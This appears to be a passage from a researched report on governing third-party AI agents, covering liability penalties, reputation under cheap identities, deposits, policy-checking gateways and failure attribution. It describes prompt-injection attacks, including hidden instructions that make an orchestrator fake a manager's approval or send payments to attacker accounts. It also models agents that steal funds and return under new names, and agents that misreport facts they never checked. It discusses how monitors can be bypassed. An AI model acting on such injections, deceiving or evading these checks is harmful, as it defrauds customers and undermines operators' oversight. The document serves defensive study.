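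Even without these objections, a vendor that sells on standard terms has little reason to accept liability for another company's product. The scheme also works less well for vendors that dislike risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmström's solution does not generally produce the best level of effort from such agents. Rasmusen proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when the outcome is poor. This contract keeps the money inside the team and can work in more situations than any other contract that does so, but it is even harder to defend as fair.

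Attribution removes much of the difficulty. If the insurer can tell who shirked, it can penalise that vendor alone. A penalty above 1 then makes care the better choice whatever the other vendor does, which eliminates the equilibrium in which both shirk. Records that distinguish vendor A's work from vendor B's are therefore valuable to the insurer even if it never recovers any damages. Records that sometimes point to the wrong vendor raise p0 for the innocent vendor and lower p1 for the guilty one.

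### Why cheap identities weaken reputation

A liability cap limits damages but not the business a vendor loses when its customers leave. In the last row of the first table, the cap fell about $13,000 short of the necessary penalty. If vendor B earned $2,000 a month in profit from the insurer's account, losing the account for seven months would make up the difference. This works only if vendor B can't win the account back under another name.

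Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. Players meet at random in each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past conduct. If names are permanent, the players can sustain almost complete cooperation by trusting newcomers and punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If names are free, a player can cheat, collect the 2 and come back as a trusted newcomer.

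Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and the newcomers put up with it in order to become established. This makes it unprofitable to cheat and start again, but genuine newcomers suffer along with the returning cheats. If a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced in each round, the average payoff is

1 − α/(2 − α)

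compared with 1 under permanent names. With a turnover of 10% the average is about 0.95, and with 20% it is about 0.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

In a market for agents, a new vendor's dues could be lower prices or small trial jobs. Friedman and Resnick's result favours lower prices, because the customer gains what the vendor loses in price, whereas a vendor limited to trivial work produces less for everybody.

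*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that trade under names anyone can create. Ethereum developers proposed a system for such agents, ERC-8004, in August 2025. It keeps public registries of agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. In the paper's model, a better and longer record brings an agent more business, but at any time the agent can instead take part of the money it handles and start again from a worse position. A better reputation therefore increases both the amount the agent can steal and what it would lose by stealing.

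An agent does better by staying honest if its lost future earnings, the cost of starting again and any financial penalty add up to more than it could gain by cheating. Suppose an established agent earns $5,000 a month more than a new one and could gain $20,000 by cheating. If it would need six months to rebuild its record, it would lose $30,000 and should stay honest. If it would need only three months, it would lose $15,000, which is less than it would gain. The speed of rebuilding therefore matters as much as the fee for a new name. An owner who runs many agents might speed up rebuilding by having them rate each other, a possibility that Gatta and colleagues mention but leave out of their model.

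Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to keep participants from changing names. A sufficiently high entry fee removes the incentive to start again under a new name, so others can trust newcomers at once. But a fee large enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. They prefer an identifier that an intermediary issues only once to each person in a given field of activity. The holder can stay anonymous, because a cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify a name without seeing it. For agents, the intermediary would have to issue identifiers to companies instead of people. The owner of a disgraced vendor can register another company, so somebody would have to decide when two companies count as the same vendor.

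### Deposits and insurance

A deposit makes it possible to collect from a vendor that has no money or has disappeared. Hua and colleagues have built such a system, which they call verifiable agent insurance, although the money comes from the vendor and nobody pools the risk. A vendor registers a promise that software can check, such as that its agent will email only people on a list. The vendor also pays a reserve into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money under fixed rules. Recording software logs the agent's tool calls and, after each one, sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the log so far, which exposes any later change to those entries.

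A customer who suspects a breach files a claim and puts up a bond. The vendor then has three days to hand its log to an independent verifier. If the log shows a breach, the customer gets the payout and the bond back; otherwise, the vendor gets the bond. A vendor that produces no log, or one that doesn't match the fingerprints, loses the claim. This matters to an operator like the insurer, which would otherwise depend on vendor B for evidence of that vendor's own breach.

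In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record permissions and similar information as structured data, detection rose to 79.8% and false positives to 7.4%. If the original rates held for the insurer and it challenged every session, a penalty of about $35,000 would deter a breach worth $20,000. The necessary penalty also depends on how often the insurer notices a breach. If it noticed only one in five, and never made an unfounded claim, p1 would be about 0.13 and the necessary penalty about $157,000.

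The system assumes that the vendor installs the recording software properly. It doesn't cover work that the agent passes to other agents without the software, so it could miss vendor B's subcontractors. The reserve can also run out. In Hua and colleagues' example, it covers ten payouts, and later claims wait until the vendor adds money. A faulty update could easily cause more than ten claims, because it reaches every customer at about the same time.

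A vendor can provide security without depositing cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could put up computing resources, or that customers could place the agent's reward in escrow with a neutral party until somebody has checked the work. Escrow suits small vendors, which may have no capital to spare. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that agents hold registered capital or insurance. Its model is the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman owner let a slave manage. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund, so if a modern version copied this feature, the deposit would become another liability cap.

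Deposits also burden honest vendors. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger stake reduces the temptation to cheat but makes honest operation more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent makes. Shavell objects to minimum-asset rules for a related reason. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage at worst, but only about $100,000 on average because accidents are rare. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude firms that could afford the average cost. In the insurer's system, the volunteers who maintain the tool server would be excluded first.

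With liability insurance, a vendor needs only enough money for the premium, not for the full liability. But a vendor with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a party has $30,000 in assets and faces $100,000 in liability, so seven tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. The operator would therefore have to require insurance as a condition of doing business.

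Compulsory insurance makes vendors more careful only if the underwriter, the company that sells the policy, can observe how careful they are. In the example of the $400,000 leak, an underwriter that can check whether vendor B tests its agent would charge about $20,000 if it does and $40,000 if it doesn't, so vendor B would spend $8,000 on testing to save about $20,000 in premiums. An underwriter that cannot check has to charge the same premium either way. Vendor B would then save $8,000 by not testing, and the policy would pay for any leak. In Shavell's model, a fully insured party in this position takes no care, even if it would have taken some without insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also finds that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what underwriters can observe. An insurance certificate shows that somebody can pay for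 a leak, but it is weak evidence of vendor B's care unless the underwriter inspects the product.

### Deterring an agent or removing it

All of these penalties fall on companies, in line with Reid and colleagues' view that deterrents do not work on agents with transient identities. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) contrasts such agents with those of older theory, which lasted long enough for a sanction to affect their later behaviour. A program usually creates a language-model agent for one task and discards it afterwards, so the agent may no longer exist by the time anybody establishes a breach. Penalising the old agent will not change how a new copy behaves unless somebody puts that information into its instructions or retrains the model. The penalty therefore has to threaten an organisation that will still exist when it falls due and can change how it builds or supervises its agents.

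Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, accept that the law must tie each agent's actions to a human, but they don't think this will be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision, because owners can't control everything such agents do. In their view, a competent agent that pursues a goal will avoid conduct that leads to a sanction if the sanction sets back that goal. The agent doesn't have to be conscious for this to work, but the law must identify the right agent, because sanctioning a different one has no deterrent effect.

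One proposal is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, make contracts and pay damages. Agents would need these resources for their goals, so those in charge would have a reason to obey the law and to delegate only to agents that share their aims. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites a similar argument, that an AI with property has something to lose. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that the motives of AI agents may differ greatly from those of people and companies, and that it is unclear whether threats would deter the agents. It adds that designers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business.

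The disagreement is about whether agents have goals stable enough for a future loss to matter to them. It makes little practical difference to an operator choosing terms today. An A-corp would itself be a lasting organisation with assets, so on either view the penalty has to fall on something that persists and can pay.

An operator can also remove an agent without deterring anyone. In Ye and Tan's system, a monitor stops any agent that exceeds its limits, regardless of the agent's goals or understanding. They mention a research system in which two agents got stuck in a loop for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. No threat would have helped, because nobody had chosen to break a rule, but a spending limit would have ended the loop early. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it,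 because the monitor receives the token count for a model call only when the call is finished.

Unlike deterrence, the decision to exclude a vendor does not depend on the vendor's gain g. Suppose that after a leak the insurer estimates a 2% chance each month of another from vendor B, with $400,000 of harm each time, for an expected loss of $8,000 a month. If a replacement has a 0.5% chance, switching reduces the expected loss by $6,000 a month, and the insurer should switch unless vendor B's service is worth more than that to it. The calculation is the same even if vendor B does not care about losing the account or has already gone out of business.

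Restricting the agent may be better still. If the insurer stops sending vendor B medical files but keeps using it for vehicle claims, it avoids this danger and loses only part of the service. Neither measure recovers a leaked file. Exclusion also fails if the same agent returns under a new name, or if the replacement runs on the same laboratory's model and follows the same hidden instructions. Persistent identity is therefore useful even to an operator that has given up on deterrence, provided the identity record also covers the upstream vendor.

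## Tests of systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect

An operator that blocks a forbidden action at its gateway doesn't have to deter the vendor or establish who was to blame. But the check must reliably tell forbidden actions from legitimate ones and add little delay. Researchers have tested such checks mainly in simulated shops, banks and airline call centres, where they can count both the breaches a check stops and the legitimate tasks it disrupts.

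### Two payments at the gateway

Suppose a claimant's car repair costs $3,200 and vendor A's orchestrator proposes to pay the garage. The proposal is a call to the payment tool, and it has no effect until the gateway passes it on. The gateway first collects four things:

- the actor, which it takes from the credentials of the connection
- the action, which is the name of the tool
- the target, here the claim and the garage's account
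- the context, such as how much the insurer has already paid on the claim

It then applies the insurer's rules, which can allow the call, refuse it, alter it or send it to a person. Finally, it logs the proposal, the facts it relied on and the decision. The payment rule could look like this:

```
on pay(claim, payee, amount):
    total = paid_so_far(claim) + amount
    if total <= 5000:
        allow
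    else if manager_approved(claim, payee, amount):
        use_up_approval(claim, payee, amount)
        allow
    else:
        refuse
        ask_manager(claim, payee, amount)
```

The insurer has paid nothing on the repair claim so far, so this payment would bring the total to $3,200, and the gateway allows it. On another claim, worth $9,000, the orchestrator tries to pay in two halves. The gateway allows the first $4,500. The second half would bring the total to $9,000, and no manager has approved it, so the gateway refuses the call and asks a claims manager for approval. If the manager approves, the orchestrator can repeat the call, which uses up the approval.

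*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that break a policy even though every step passes its own check. The running total prevents that kind of failure here. The paper's examples of where this matters include underwriting systems that AIG and Allianz have announced, in which a request passes through a sequence of specialised agents. Even a running total can fail if the gateway handles two payments on the same claim at once, because it may check both against the total before adding either to it.

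The gateway should take the total and the approval from the insurer's own systems. If it relied on the orchestrator to report a manager's approval, an instruction hidden in a claimant's document could make the orchestrator report one that was never given. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a gateway that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. They also prefer rules that allow an action only when a fact is present over rules that forbid an action when a fact is present. If the approval system is down, "pay only with approval" stops the payment, but "do not pay if a manager has objected" lets it through.

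### Writing rules by hand or compiling them from a policy

An engineer can write the payment rule in code in a few minutes, and anyone who reads code can check it. A long policy takes far more work, and someone has to update the code whenever the policy changes. The effort can still be worthwhile, as in an earlier system cited by Yu and colleagues, where four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on simulated airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

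AgentSpec is a small language in which engineers write rules for agents, each with a trigger, a check and a response. A language model can also write the rules. Yu and colleagues report that model-written rules for agents that act in physical settings had a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 71%. This means few of their alarms were false, but they missed almost three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

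*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn a whole policy document into code. A language model lists which statements in the document apply to which tool, and writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. It converts the examples into tests, then writes guard code and revises it until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. An expert can correct the list and the code. The guards run before each tool call, and if a call breaks the policy, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan. The software is called ToolGuard, and Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a component for agent workflows that uses it to generate guards from written policies.

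Zwerdling and colleagues tested the guards on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with a written policy. They chose 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent handled 45.0% of attempts correctly without guards and 68.5% with them. The share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that share only to 27.3%.

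Because all 22 requests break the policy, these figures don't show how often the guards refuse legitimate requests. In a separate check of the code, the best guards passed 82% of hand-written tests on average, or 75% when software had also made the list of statements. They failed more often on requests that complied with the policy, which suggests they may refuse some legitimate requests. The guards also can't catch an omission. If the policy entitles a customer to a cancellation but the agent never calls the cancellation tool, no guard runs.

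Yu and colleagues, of the company Corners, studied the errors a language model makes when it compiles policies into rules. One policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Their compiler looks for such errors by checking each rule against the list of tools and the inputs they accept. It repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. When they switched these checks off in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

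A rule can also work as written but misstate the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations through the rule, which would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. The insurer could replay last year's claims in the same way before it switches on a new rule.

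*LEANGUARD* (2026) places a formally verified check between a model and its tools, so that a tool call runs only if it meets the policy's formal conditions. The mathematical proof behind such a check can rule out errors in applying a rule, but someone still has to establish that the rule matches the policy.

Yu and colleagues tested their compiled rules on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. Their agent used an open model with 26 billion parameters.

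| Test | Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline | Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop | Changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Shop | Tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Bank, under attack | Attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% |
| Bank, no attack | Tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |

Breaches in the airline and shop tests were counted using a separate set of hand-written rules, since a gateway scored by its own checks would always do well. The fall in breaches is large however the policy is read, but the starting rates depend on the reading. Without the check, the airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of changes, or 36.8% if a customer's single "yes" can cover several changes. The airline agent also made fewer changes with the check in place, 116 compared with 353.

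None of the differences in completed tasks in the table is statistically significant. The airline agent did become more consistent, with a significant rise in the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts, from 21.2% to 34.4%. In a sample of 43 airline requests that the check refused, four refusals were clearly wrong, because the rule against modifying basic-economy flights also blocked cabin upgrades that the policy permits.

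The banking results are the most relevant to the insurer. The gateway let the agent pay only accounts that the user had named or had paid before, and this stopped every payment to an attacker's account. It also refused to pay a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. This is normal in insurance claims, where a garage the insurer has never dealt with will put its account number on its invoice. The insurer would need a separate way to verify new payees, or its gateway would refuse many honest claims. The loss of legitimate work was much greater in a simulated workplace chat system. Repairing a rule that had never fired cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

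Attackers could still misdirect money to accounts the user had paid before. In one run with a different model, the agent obeyed hidden instructions and sent four payments of $10,000 each to such accounts. None of the bank's three rules concerned amounts, so the gateway allowed all four.

### A language model as the judge

Code is good at comparing amounts and dates, but many rules depend on what the agent and the customer said. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the agent offered insurance and the customer answered. In the paper's system, a second language model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist before the agent makes any change. It either allows the change or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation of the booking.

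They compared this judge with ToolGuard's compiled guards on 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent got right on all four attempts.

| Agent's model | No check | Compiled guards | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The compiled guards made two of the three agents worse because they blocked legitimate changes. In 26 of the tasks, the agent was supposed to carry out the customer's request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this reliably in 50.0% of them without a check, in 19.2% with the compiled guards and in 57.7% with the judge. In the other 24 tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse, and all three agents did so in every attempt with the judge.

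The judge's improvement is statistically supported when results from the three models are pooled, but for individual models the uncertainty range often includes zero effect. The comparison may also put ToolGuard at some disadvantage. Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that can consult the conversation, but Kang and colleagues report that the generated guards had no access to it. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from their own judge's input, the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at legitimate tasks.

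Yu and colleagues also built a model-based judge on the same principle. With it, the agent completed about as many airline tasks as with their compiled rules (47.2% compared with 47.6%). However, the average conversation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3, because the judge needed a model call for every change, while the compiled rules took about three microseconds per decision. With a smaller, locally run model as the judge, the agent completed 16% of tasks in all five attempts, half the figure for the compiled rules.

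Judges also make factual mistakes. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess 160 changes and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77 changes, and in 30 of these the transcript showed that the judge was wrong about a fact. For instance, it ruled that customers who had booked 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. The hand-written rules were wrong in three cases, and nearly all the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy. An operator would therefore do better to check amounts, dates and account numbers with code, and use a judge only for rules that depend on the conversation.

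Training a model specifically as a judge may help. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one at AWS AI Labs on tool calls whose outcomes they had recorded. Every breach in their test used a tool the agent was allowed to use, so a list of permitted tools would have caught none. Compared with giving the agent the policy, the trained judge cut the rate of successful attacks by 40–44% and wrongly rejected fewer harmless requests. At that rate, more than half of the previously successful attacks would still get through.

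*PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses the omissions that a guard on tool calls can't catch. It turns the policy into a map of required steps, tracks each request's progress and prompts the agent to take the next step. This raised the share of tasks completed in all four attempts by 20 percentage points on average.

### What the agent does after a refusal

Blocking an action that would break a rule leaves the customer's request unfinished. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a gateway can instead change the action so that the task can still be completed. In their simulation, a seller's agent negotiates with 50 difficult buyers. Some invent a personal crisis to get a lower price, some try to obtain the seller's bank details, and others give the agent false system commands. The agent may not offer a price below $90. If it offers $85, the gateway changes the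 offer to $90 and lets the negotiation continue.

With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the layer reduced the share of negotiations that contained a breach from 88% to zero and raised the share that ended in a deal without a breach from 12% to 96%. The average length of a negotiation also fell from 38.8 seconds to 18.5, because the two sides stopped haggling over prices the seller could not accept. With Qwen-3.5, however, the layer added about four seconds to negotiations that were already short.

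Another run, with the same number of buyers, separates the effect of refusing from the effect of altering:

| Control on the seller's agent | Rate of executed breaches | Deals without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Policy in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Refusal of every breach | 0% | 62% |
| Refusal and alteration | 0% | 94% |

Stating the policy in the prompt did not help in this test. Only refusing actions that broke the policy stopped the breaches but lost about a third of the deals, and altering those actions recovered most of the lost deals. Shi and colleagues also compared their layer with ToolGuard on matched negotiations. Neither system allowed a breach, but the layer reached a valid deal in all 50 negotiations and ToolGuard did so in 60%. ToolGuard allowed only one retry after each refusal, and Shi and colleagues say the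 result doesn't mean it is weaker in general.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, partly because a layer that raises every offer below $90 cannot let one through. Also, 50 negotiations without a breach are compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 6%. Shi and colleagues did not test a buyer who works out the rule and could therefore push every offer down to exactly $90. The seller's average return, after a small charge for each round, fell from about $27 to $18, although the higher figure includes gains from negotiations in which the agent broke the rules.

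Altering an action is a suitable way to enforce a rule only if the altered action still serves its purpose. The insurer can't use alteration for the payment limit, because cutting a $9,000 settlement to $5,000 would underpay the claimant. It could use alteration for part of the health-data rule. If the orchestrator sends a garage a message that includes a sentence about the driver's injuries, the gateway can delete that sentence and deliver the rest.

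### Limits on what an agent may consume

A gateway can also enforce a budget without judging the content of an action. Ye and Tan tested budgets on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and another reviewed it, and they repeated this until the code passed. Ye and Tan ran each problem twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The agents with a budget also received regular updates on how much they had left.

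The token budget cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Most of the reduction probably came from a few runs that used far more tokens than the rest, since the standard deviation without a budget was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which is not a statistically significant difference, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. In a separate test with 24 crisis-communication tasks, one agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything, while the agent with limits finished the same task.

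These tests concern waste, but an agent can break every rule of conduct while staying within its budget. A budget still helps the insurer by limiting how much damage a breach can do. For example, a daily cap on payments limits what a hijacked orchestrator can pay out before anyone notices.

### What happens on the vendor's servers

In the tests by Yu, Kang, Shi and their colleagues, every change the agent could make passed through the check. The insurer can check only actions that cross its own boundary. Its gateway can stop the orchestrator from sending a medical file to an unlisted service, but it can't stop vendor B's agent from passing the file on. Better rules or a better judge don't help, because the gateway's log is the same whether or not the agent does this, and so fails Bulling and colleagues' test for monitoring.

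Ye and Tan's monitor can't see inside a single model call either, and for the insurer, vendor B's entire job is one such call.

The boundary also restricts which checks the insurer can use on vendor A's orchestrator. Kang and colleagues' judge depends on the full conversation, but the insurer sees only its own settings and the traffic at the gateway. Unless vendor A shares the conversation, a judge at the gateway may be in much the same position as the judge that completed no legitimate tasks. The payment rule avoids this problem because it uses only the call and the insurer's records.

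How well an agent recovers from a refusal also depends on the vendor's model, because the agent has to understand why the gateway refused a call and find a permitted way forward. Kang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered less reliably from the compiled guards' refusals than the other two models did. A vendor may also replace the model without telling its customers. Yu and colleagues' airline rules still worked after one change of model. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the check reduced the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy from 86.9% to 7.1%. The share of tasks completed rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, even though the agent made only 28 changes with the check in place, compared with 413 without it.

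The insurer can use its gateway to limit the possible harm on the vendor's side. It can remove diagnoses from files when the fraud check needs only dates and amounts, send vendor B only doubtful claims, and cap the number of files it sends per day. To go further, it would need a check that runs where the vendor's agent runs.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes an architecture that separates the power to write an agent's rules from the power to carry out the work and the power to judge it. Agents would work inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program is running. An independent check would come before the system released any result or took any irreversible step, and a shared log would record what each agent did. In the insurer's case, vendor B's agent would have to do its fraud check inside such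 an environment, under rules that both companies had accepted.

This is a research proposal. Ruan's working paper from the NetX Foundation has not been peer reviewed, and its main case study, on settling cross-border payments, is a design exercise, not a trial. The paper therefore has no figures to compare with the breach rates and delays above. The benefit would also depend on where the model runs. If vendor B ran its agent in the protected environment but kept calling a model on the laboratory's servers, the file would still leave the environment, and a wrapper could check only what went to the laboratory and what came back. Vendor B would have to agree to all of this, and a customer on standard terms has little means of persuading it.

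## Tests of methods for finding which component broke a rule

Suppose a claimant's medical file turns up at a translation company that isn't on the insurer's list. Vendor A's orchestrator, vendor B's fraud-checking agent and the laboratory's model all handled the file. The insurer's gateway has no record of sending it to the translation company. Before the insurer penalises anyone, it has to find out which agent sent the file, which organisation is responsible for that agent, and whether sending it caused the harm.

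Identifying the agent does not always identify the organisation behind it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways a company can lose this link even among its own agents: several parties may share one account, an agent may serve several people without recording whose task it was doing, or nothing may connect the agent's identifier to an owner. They think existing identity technology can prevent all three. Showing that an agent broke a rule also does not prove that it caused the harm. If the claimant's employer learned of the diagnosis from another source, the agent that sent the file still broke the rule but did not cause that harm.

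### Records that several companies can join

Reid and colleagues propose a joint audit log for agents that work across company boundaries. Every agent has an identifier that leads to an organisation any participant can verify. Each company keeps and signs the segment of the log that covers what its own agents did in its own systems. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can make but anyone can check. The log must also reveal any later changes to it.

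One way to expose altered log entries is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If a company changes an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. The company could recalculate the whole chain, so it also has to give the other companies its latest hash at regular intervals. Hua and colleagues' insurance system does this after every tool call.

For the leaked file, the joined record might look like this:

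| Segment | Signed entry |
|---|---|
| Vendor A | Orchestrator copy A-17 sends file F to vendor B for claim 4411 |
| Insurer | Gateway passes file F from A-17 to vendor B |
| Vendor B | Fraud agent copy B-203 receives file F |
| Vendor B | B-203 sends file F to the laboratory's model |
| Vendor B | B-203 returns a fraud score for claim 4411 |
| Insurer | Gateway receives the score and passes it to A-17 |

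F stands for a hash of the file, so the companies can match their entries without copying a diagnosis into the log. Vendor B signed for the file, so it cannot plausibly deny receiving it. But no entry mentions the translation company. Either somebody left an entry out, or the file leaked by a route that no log covers, such as a stolen backup at vendor A.

If B-203 sent the file and vendor B omitted the entry, vendor B's signatures would still be valid and its hashes would still match. According to Reid and colleagues, a signature proves only that the signer committed to the accuracy of the record, not that the action happened. The hashes show that nobody has changed the record since the others received them, but not that it was true or complete at the time.

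The commitment is still useful. If the translation company can show that it received the file from vendor B's servers, this reveals that the account vendor B signed is incomplete. The most reliable entries are those that both the sender and the receiver record, such as the handover at the gateway. The insurer can get such paired records only for traffic that enters or leaves its own systems.

An agent can make a false entry without intending to deceive. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with private files and tools. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", but it had never contacted the agent that held the document. Others marked a customer's records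 as pending because a tool had not issued them, when they had not yet called the tool. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

Shekkizhar and colleagues add that an outsider can't distinguish such a mistake from deliberate deception without logs of what happened in the agent's environment. The signed segments should therefore come from the software that executes the agent's actions, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

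### Agent identity standards in late 2026

A joint record needs identifiers that all the companies accept. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. In February, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. For penalties to work, a temporary identity would have to be traceable to the vendor.

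The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles for NIST. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. The principles are not yet a standard that a vendor could certify against. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all of them, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

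A2A and MCP supply only part of this. A2A's signed Agent Card describes a service, so it does not identify the copy of the agent that handled claim 4411. Blycha and colleagues noted that neither protocol determines who is legally responsible for that copy.

Vendors may also adopt incompatible identity systems. Reid and colleagues warn of this for agents built on Microsoft, Amazon and Google frameworks, and note that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. For now, the insurer would have to agree on identifiers and log formats with each vendor separately.

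### The earliest decisive mistake

Even a complete log may contain several mistakes, most of which made no difference. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the one that matters by a counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with the correct action, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if

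Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Suppose the orchestrator copies the wrong policy number into a request at step 3, Vendor B's agent then checks the wrong customer at step 5, and the orchestrator pays a fraudulent claim at step 8. The payment is the visible failure, and refusing it would have prevented the loss. Copying the right policy number would also have prevented it, so the error at step 3 is the one that counts.

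Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require web searches or work with files. Software had assembled a team of agents for each of 126 attempts, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a five-agent system designed by people. Three experts spent 84 hours in total identifying the decisive mistakes, and were unsure about 15–30% of their own answers.

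The benchmark's first tests had GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but it succeeded only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the step.

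Agent accuracy is easier to achieve than step accuracy. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, the same agent may act many times in a log, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Such a result would be poor evidence in a dispute, because a vendor facing a penalty will want to know what its agent did wrong, and the insurer would be pointing to the wrong step.

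Later methods have done much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards through the information that led to it. A language model marks where an error entered, which steps passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. A second search looks for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure.

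The table compares this method, EMFA, with the 2025 methods and with CHIEF, the previous best at finding the step in Liao and colleagues' comparison. None of the methods had access to the correct answer to the question the agents had failed to answer.

| Method | Right agent, designed system | Right step, designed system | Right agent, assembled teams | Right step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
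| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Step by step (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Repeated halving (2025) | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

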